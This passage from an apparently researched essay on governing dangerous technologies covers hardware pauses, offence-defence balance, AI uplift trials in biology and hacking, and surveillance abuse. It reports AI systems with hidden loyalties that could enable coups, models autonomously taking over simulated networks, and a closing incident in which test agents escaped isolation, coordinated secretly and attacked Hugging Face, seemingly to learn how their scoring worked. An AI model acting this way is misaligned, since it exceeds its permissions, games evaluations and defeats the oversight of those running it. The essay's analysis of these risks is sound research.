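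The proposal covers hardware as it "gets produced" and leaves open what happens to the millions of chips already in use. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new chips carry the lock from a certain date. The old chips would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. A 90 per cent cut would be possible only after about three years and four months, and a 99 per cent cut after six years and eight months, although the wait would be shorter if old chips wore out.

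Governments would also have a reason to hoard old chips. If a state secretly kept enough to provide 5 per cent of the world's computing power, and a pause cut the total by 90 per cent, its share would rise to half. The register and the search for hidden chips would therefore have to come before the lock. Software updates could add licences to old chips sooner, but a state with good engineers could probably remove them.

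The pause would also weaken as AI systems came to need less computing power. If better methods let developers build an equally capable system with a third of the computing power each year, they would offset a 90 per cent cut in about two years. At that rate, a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 11,000 after two years and under 4,000 after three, well below what satellites can reliably detect. The pause would probably last somewhat longer than two years, because it would slow the experiments that lead to better methods. Baker and colleagues doubt that any such limit can hold indefinitely, and they want verification to show governments what the newest systems can do so that defenders can prepare before others catch up.

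Any one of the three signatories could shut down the machines by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing in a real emergency, the chance that at least one would refuse is about 97 per cent. But if each also had a 1 per cent chance each year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a bribe or a threat from a government, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 3 per cent a year. Letting the machines run on any two signatures would cut that to about 0.03 per cent, but would also reduce the chance of a pause in a real emergency to 78 per cent.

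All three bodies might also collude, refusing to sign in public while secretly sending signatures to a favoured government. Buterin suggests that the machines could require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that the bodies couldn't restart one government's machines without restarting everyone's. This doesn't help if a manufacturer leaves the lock out of the hardware it makes for its own country's army. Random inspections would have to catch that.

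A pause would also stop medical research and any hospital or factory that depended on the affected machines. The power that relied on AI most would lose the most, so the leading power would probably be the hardest to persuade.

### Large sites and small laboratories

Nuclear work is unusually easy to check because the materials are radioactive and industrial enrichment takes a large plant. The IAEA applies its checks at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide, and few people outside those sites notice.

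Inspectors have almost nothing to count in biology. Microbes multiply, so a scientist could take a speck from a freezer and grow enough for an attack without noticeably reducing the stock. The same small room and equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. To tell which, inspectors would have to read notebooks and question researchers about their plans at a great many hospitals, universities and companies. Orders for synthetic DNA are easier to watch because they pass through suppliers.

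Nobody has built the self-copying machines that Drexler described, so nobody knows what a nanotechnology inspector would look for. If the first ones needed large laboratories, other powers might be able to watch the laboratories. A desktop machine that could copy itself would be as hard to count as a microbe and could make many more things. If it could make enriched uranium, it would also remove the main advantage of nuclear inspection.

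Training an advanced AI model resembles nuclear work because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The finished model is more like biology because it is only a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of most of their scheme, partly to limit government overreach, but they admit that an advanced model might be dangerous even on a small scale. Verified limits on large data centres could therefore delay a dangerous capability, but would do little to stop a person who already had a copy of the model.

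Monitoring only large sites also spares most people from surveillance. The world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips could fill at most about 2,000 sites of 10,000 chips each, and inspectors can count the chips there without learning anything about a private person. If dangerous training needed only 100 chips, inspectors might have to check about 200,000 sites. If it needed eight, the number in many ordinary AI servers, there could be about 2.5 million sites, including university departments, small companies and some people's homes.

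Even a large data centre handles private information, such as people's conversations with chatbots. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could turn hardware monitoring against individuals who use the chips for legitimate purposes. A power meter shows how heavily a chip is being used but not whose words it is processing, so inspectors should use power meters instead of detailed records of chip activity wherever they are accurate enough.

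## Does wider access favour attackers?

Restricting a dangerous technology makes sense only if open access would help attackers more than defenders. Whether it would depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how many resources attack takes and how well it works compared with defence. This balance differs between technologies, and it can shift as both sides use a technology more.

### When both sides do more

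Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their main cases is the hunt for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers make enough effort to find *A* of them, defenders make enough to find *D*, and each side finds a random selection. The average number of flaws the attackers can use is then:

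min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

"Min" means the smaller of two numbers, since nobody can find more flaws than exist. The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attackers find by the share the defenders miss. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, it gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
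| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into searching for flaws, attackers benefit at first, because two small random searches seldom turn up the same ones. Defenders benefit later, because they eventually find every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where a thinly spread army leaves gaps for the attacker. France did not extend its Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. They think the war might have gone noticeably better for France if both sides had had twice the resources.

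The table is less reassuring if a single flaw is enough for a disaster. When each side finds nine of the ten flaws, attackers have an average of 0.9 usable flaws, the same as when each side finds only one. Finding almost every flaw may therefore give little protection against the worst weapons.

But wider access rarely increases effort equally. Honest programmers far outnumber criminals, and if defenders always found three times as many flaws as attackers, the attackers' average would never rise above about 0.83. Both sides might also use the same AI tools and find the same flaws, which would help defenders. However, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, whereas companies release new code every day. There is also some evidence that both sides once found only a small share of the flaws, because in 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, estimated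 that outsiders rediscovered only about 6 per cent of a private stock of zero-days in a year. If that was typical, more searching by everyone would have helped attackers.

In some kinds of conflict, defenders may never catch up. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, the ship fires one interceptor at each, and an interceptor hits 80 per cent of the time. On average, two missiles get through. With a hundred missiles and a hundred interceptors, twenty get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

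They left pathogens to later research. By their reasoning, vaccines made for one pathogen at a time might never catch up with attackers, but air filters could, because the number of public buildings is finite.

### Who gains from publication

Publishing a dangerous discovery may help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that the attackers who gain most are those skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. A well-funded spy agency may already know it, and an untrained person cannot apply it. Defenders gain if publication prompts them to look for a remedy, a remedy exists, and people can adopt it at a reasonable cost.

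Software usually meets these conditions. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair can reach users automatically over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Security researchers therefore commonly warn the software's maker before publishing. Biology is less favourable because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Locks are another bad case. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

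Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, such as the claim that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe think openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in software, because many of the harms have no simple patch. They also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same result, and argue that researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

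Keeping knowledge secret does little if attackers can work it out. Between 1964 and 1967, an American nuclear weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design, so secrecy was not the main barrier to a bomb. AI could make other secrets easier to reconstruct. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological software from limited public information. If they can, developers will gain less protection by withholding part of a method.

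### How many people would try?

Most violent groups want territory, political concessions or an audience, which they cannot get if everyone is dead. But a few people do want everyone dead. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres describes several kinds, including apocalyptic believers, extreme environmentalists, people who see extinction as the only way to end suffering, and killers with a grudge against humanity. Eric Harris, one of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that no one should survive. The two had planted large bombs in the school cafeteria, but the bombs failed to explode.

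Such cases prove that the motive exists but not how common it is. Records of lesser crimes provide a rough check on Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million has it. The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley counted about 170 people who carried out mass public shootings with at least four deaths in the United States between 1966 and 2019. That is about three a year, or one a year for every 80 million residents. At the same rate, there would be about 100 such killers a year worldwide. If one in a hundred of them wanted to kill without limit, about one person a year would be willing to use an easily made pathogen.

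Airline pilots may be a better comparison for specialists, because they pass medical checks and could kill a hundred people at any time. Official inquiries attributed five passenger crashes between 1994 and 2015 to a pilot's own actions, although other authorities disputed some of these findings. If about 200,000 airline pilots were working in an average year, that is roughly one crash for every million years of pilots' work. At that rate, 50,000 specialists would produce an attacker about once every twenty years.

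Both comparisons probably overstate the danger from a weapon that is difficult to make. A pilot needs only a few minutes to crash a plane, and may want to die without caring much who else does. Someone building a pathogen has to keep wanting mass death through months of failed experiments. But the comparisons leave out people who would attack only if they had a more powerful weapon. Given these comparisons, it is unreasonable to assume that nobody would try, but the number of people who would could easily be ten or a hundred times smaller or larger than an estimate based on them.

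### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars and university-trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that Armageddon was coming. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, described the sect's long series of failures. In 1990 it sprayed what it thought was botulinum toxin around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, but the strain was a harmless one that vets use as a vaccine.

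The cult Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway the following year. But the plant it had built to make about 70 tonnes of the gas never worked properly, and members made the gas released in Tokyo in a hurry, so it was impure.

Danzig and colleagues put much of this down to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. The police had barely interfered with the sect for most of those five years, so outside pressure does not explain the failures. Bad management might explain some of them, since Asahara promoted people for loyalty. A better-run group with the same money might have done far more harm. A single case cannot show how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the work and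 how much to the faults of the people who attempted it. Danzig compared relying on such failures to playing Russian roulette, because one failed attempt does not mean the next will fail.

We also can't tell from this case what the same people would achieve with better tools. Some of their mistakes were factual errors that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, but others came from poor technique, where advice helps less. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

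They claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Aum's biologists had basic skills and still failed, which is a reason to doubt the claim. But an AI system might supply the expert judgment the biologists lacked, so their failure is weaker evidence about an attacker in 2026 than about one in 1993.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI helps beginners. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models, with some of the models' safety filters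 switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

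Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

That range covers very different worlds. Imagine twenty serious attempts to make a pathogen, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. If AI multiplied each attempt's chance by 0.74, the figure would fall to about 53 per cent. Multiplying by 1.42 would raise it to about 77 per cent, and by 2.62 to about 94 per cent. (The 5 per cent is invented, and a whole attack is not a single task, so only the spread is informative.)

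The trial's result is imprecise because so few people completed the core tasks. The designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to do so. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

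Even a precise result would not have measured the danger from a real attacker. An attack would be harder than the trial in some ways, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and join the tasks into one project. But participants worked only four hours a day for eight weeks, while an attacker might persist for years. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. It recommends running new trials about every six months.

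Beginners gained much more from AI when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison group. AI models working alone often did better still. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22 per cent on average, beginners with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models by themselves 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The beginners were evidently not getting the best out of the models, and more practice or a better interface could change that.

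An obvious explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that wrong advice also contributed. They re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task in Hong's trial. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 (21 per cent) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 went into their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, so their success rate may have been as high as 41 per cent.

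People who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice might not have raised everyone else to 41 per cent. Still, this kind of barrier falls as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They reanalysed old data, however, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The mid-2025 result is therefore reassuring about the models of that time but is weak evidence about current ones.

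Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for people who already have expertise matters more and will come first. This is plausible, because experts can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. But there are far fewer experts than beginners, so a large gain for experts might add fewer attackers than a small gain for everyone else.

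Automation could eventually make manual skill less important for both groups. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. People still prepared the chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that beginners could do anything dangerous with such a system.

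### Breaking into software and repairing it

Cyberattacks require no manual skill, so computer-based tests resemble real attacks more closely. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of an entire simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

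A month later, a newer version took over the same network in six out of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three out of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, although it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*).

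An attacker who can keep trying does not need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 97 per cent of the time. But real defenders may notice a failed attempt and block the next one, whereas the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* explains that AISI also told the model to attack and gave it network access. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems. AISI's results are strong evidence of danger to small organizations with poor security and weaker evidence of danger to a bank.

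Defenders can use the same systems to look for flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Repairs took about 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In April 2026 Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A search on that scale could bring an old, heavily tested program close to the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, where more effort favours defenders.

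Most software projects do not have as many staff as Mozilla to repair flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Somebody, often a volunteer, has to check each report, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the repair, and some do not do so in time. Microsoft released a repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

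Releasing a repair can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Suppose that each week, half of the machines still unprotected install the repair. If attackers need four weeks to work out an attack, about 6 per cent of machines are still exposed when it comes. If AI cuts their work to one day, about 91 per cent are exposed. Defenders could therefore become much better at finding flaws and still leave more machines open to attack, unless repairs also reach users much faster.

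Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and shared it with a group of large technology companies, which gave some defenders the kind of head start Toner recommends. Giving more defenders access would also help, because the organizations with the weakest security are the least likely to be invited to an early-access programme.

### Evidence that would change the answer

For biology, the most useful evidence would be a larger laboratory trial with current models. If beginners with AI completed the core tasks several times as often as those without it, the case for restricting access would be much stronger. A similar gain among trained biologists would be more alarming, and so would automated laboratories that did risky work for customers they had not checked. The case would be weaker if repeated trials found that many participants completed the tasks but AI gave them little or no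 advantage. Better protection would also weaken it, such as effective air filters in most public buildings or the ability to get a vaccine for a new virus to most of the world within a few months. At present the evidence of danger from beginners is weak, but the possible harm is so large and the models are changing so fast that it would be rash to assume they will stay harmless.

The key measure for software is how long flaws stay unfixed on ordinary machines compared with how long attackers take to exploit them. The case for open access would be stronger if new AI tools searched old programs and found almost nothing, or if small organizations began installing fixes within a day. It would be weaker if AI systems regularly broke into networks with alert defenders, or if the backlog of unfixed flaws kept growing. Well-maintained programs will probably become safer and neglected ones more dangerous,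 so there may never be one answer for all software.

Wider access to nuclear knowledge has changed little, because clever outsiders have been able to design a credible bomb for sixty years. A cheap enrichment method that a small group could hide in an ordinary building would be much more worrying. Each year that states still need large plants to enrich uranium is modest evidence that no such method is close.

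Drones are spreading quickly. If each interception costs the defender more than the drone costs the attacker, larger swarms will favour the attacker. Cheap defensive drones that could each destroy several attacking drones would instead favour the defender.

In nanotechnology, a working prototype of Drexler's self-copying machine would be the first real evidence of danger. The danger would then depend on whether the machine needed rare materials or constant laboratory support, and whether a defence could spread as fast as the machine copied itself.

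## Can those who monitor and restrict be restrained?

A government able to stop every would-be attacker could use the same powers against its critics. Most countries have laws against this, but the laws help only if somebody can discover a breach and make officials stop.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what would allow a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, to last. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not survive very long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao's death. Both changes came from successors who had lost faith in the old methods. Caplan thinks freer and richer countries helped cause these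 changes by showing rulers and subjects that another system worked better.

A totalitarian world government would have no foreign countries to invade it, shelter its refugees or make it look bad. Better surveillance would let it find opponents, including doubters within the ruling party, before they could organize. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. In the chapter, he lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall and raises it to 25 per cent if only one is left.

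These are guesses, but arithmetic supports his emphasis on removing every cause of collapse. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, and has about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to only about one in 23,000, while cutting the risk to 0.2 per cent raises it to about 14 per cent. Surveillance that merely made revolt harder would therefore not be enough to make a regime last that long. North Korea, however, has lasted since 1948 beside a much richer and freer neighbour, so rivals abroad do not guarantee that a tyranny will fall.

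New technology could also weaken the internal causes of collapse. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours sees some chance that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon let powerful totalitarian states become stable, though it considers this less likely than some other global catastrophes. Hanson's fear of a world government that never ends, described earlier, rests on similar reasoning.

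### A strong state with a strong society

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty requires a capable state and citizens organized well enough to control it. In their account, people live under warlords, feuds or oppressive customs if the state is weak, and under a despot if the state is strong but society is weak. The corridor is the narrow space between these outcomes. To stay in it, state and society must each keep growing stronger to match the other, which the book calls the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in place.

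Their formal model treats this as a contest in which both sides invest in strength. Extra effort helps most when the contest is close, so evenly matched sides both keep investing. A side that falls far behind gains little from trying and gives up. For example, suppose citizens have strength *c*, the state has strength *s*, and citizens win a dispute with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(*s* − *c*)). A little extra strength then raises the citizens' chances about fourteen times as much when the two sides are equal as when the citizens are four units behind.

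On this view, a government could safely acquire more power to prevent attacks if courts, journalists and voters gained the power to control it just as quickly. The theory gives much less reason for optimism about a High-tech Panopticon built in a hurry after a disaster, because the state's power would suddenly outgrow that of its citizens, who might never catch up. Acemoglu and Robinson support their account mainly with historical cases, from ancient Athens to modern China, but no state in history has been able to watch everyone all the time.

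### What American overseers found

The United States has published much about its own agencies' failures since 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many of the agency's secrets. One leaked court order required part of the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. Documents that the government then declassified showed that the NSA had compared incoming call records with an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, though it had established the required grounds for suspicion for only 1,935 of them. The secret court that supervises such surveillance learned this in January 2009, more than two and a half years after it first approved the programme.

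Some NSA employees abused the agency's surveillance systems for personal reasons. In September 2013 its inspector general told a senator about 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003, several of which involved spying on partners or former partners.

The FBI broke the rules on a much larger scale. It can search messages that the government collects from foreigners abroad, including messages Americans sent them. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau then changed its software so that staff no longer searched this data by default, and tightened the rules on justifying searches. Its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November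 2021 to about 119,000 the following year.

Most of these failures seem to have come from carelessness and bad design, and nobody used them to seize power. But they show that officials can break rules on a large scale for years before a court finds out, even in a country with inspectors, judges and a free press. They also show that overseers can sometimes fix the problem once they know about it.

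The public has often learned about secret surveillance only because somebody broke the law. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the surveillance of foreigners' messages because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted theirs. Edward Snowden's leak then gave Verizon customers proof that the government was collecting their phone records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized this bulk collection, and the following month Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one. An official oversight board had already found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

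An earlier reform began similarly. In 1971 activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent newspapers documents about the bureau's secret campaign against political groups. A Senate investigation followed, and in 1978 Congress began requiring warrants for national-security wiretaps inside the country.

A surveillance system good enough to catch every plotter would probably also have caught the burglars and Snowden. It would therefore weaken one of the main ways people have discovered surveillance abuse, unless the law gave insiders a safe way to report wrongdoing.

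### Cameras and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether surveillance technology helps a government that faces protests. They combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 reported episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020. Local authorities bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

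Protests often fade on their own, so comparing them before and after police bought facial recognition would prove little. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have bought. When the weather favoured protest, places that had already bought more facial recognition saw less unrest than others. Police spending also helped to fund the companies that supplied the technology, which produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a contract, including some for commercial customers.

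The evidence is strong for a subject on which governments publish so little, but the unrest data came from news reports. If officials with more cameras also stopped more local reporting, the fall in protest would look larger than it was. Protest also remained possible despite the cameras. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

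### When rulers no longer need people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but their commanders did not order them to attack, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Refusal does not always work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

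*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly train a system to serve him while it appeared to serve its users, and that system might pass the same loyalty on to later systems it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan and outfight everyone else. The paper argues that this could happen even in established democracies.

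Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. All ten will obey only about 11 per cent of the time. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, and the model has the same 20 per cent chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so the coup goes ahead 80 per cent of the time. The ruler can also test the model in advance and retrain it until it never refuses, which would be harder to do with commanders.

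Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading developers more closely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one supplier's hidden instructions could not control the whole army.

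Each measure has a weakness. The people who enforce a developer's rules may work for the person planning the coup. Audits can miss a hidden loyalty in an AI system, just as inspectors can miss a hidden trigger in a monitoring system. Sharing advanced systems spreads dangerous capabilities, although a developer could share the systems with legislators, courts and auditors without publishing them. No AI system has yet carried out a coup, so the argument about AI-enabled coups rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. There is much stronger evidence that past rulers depended on other people.

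### A supplier that refused

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could refuse to let its government use a product for domestic surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

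On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use an emergency production law to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even unrelated business. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military decisions. The court's statement of facts describes a dispute over contract terms but no actual plan for mass surveillance.

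On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that the government had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand and had misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Defense Department had Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off or see how the department used it. Lin rejected some of Anthropic's other claims and left the department free to choose another supplier.

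On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this exclusion relied on a different law, which covers risks from "any person" and does not require hostile intent. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself limit military operations. It accepted that the department had skipped required procedures, but considered the error harmless. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but said the law applied to the company's conduct regardless of its motives. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft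 Henderson, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

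The courts protected Anthropic's right to criticize the government, but they did not stop the government from turning to other suppliers. Hegseth told the company that he had many others who had never raised the same concerns. If each of five suppliers had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be only 17 per cent. Refusal restrains a ruler who needs everyone's cooperation, as with the ten commanders, but not one who needs only one willing supplier. Buying from several companies guards against one company's secret loyalty, but it also makes each company's refusal easier to ignore.

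A good democratic objection to relying on companies at all is that nobody elected them and they could also obstruct legitimate defence. A law against mass surveillance would bind both the department and every supplier, and voters could change it.

### The holder as a source of harm

Giving a dangerous capability only to trusted organizations also assumes that they can control it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier from the defenders' side, gives reason to doubt this. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

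METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized, although OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents from each other. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

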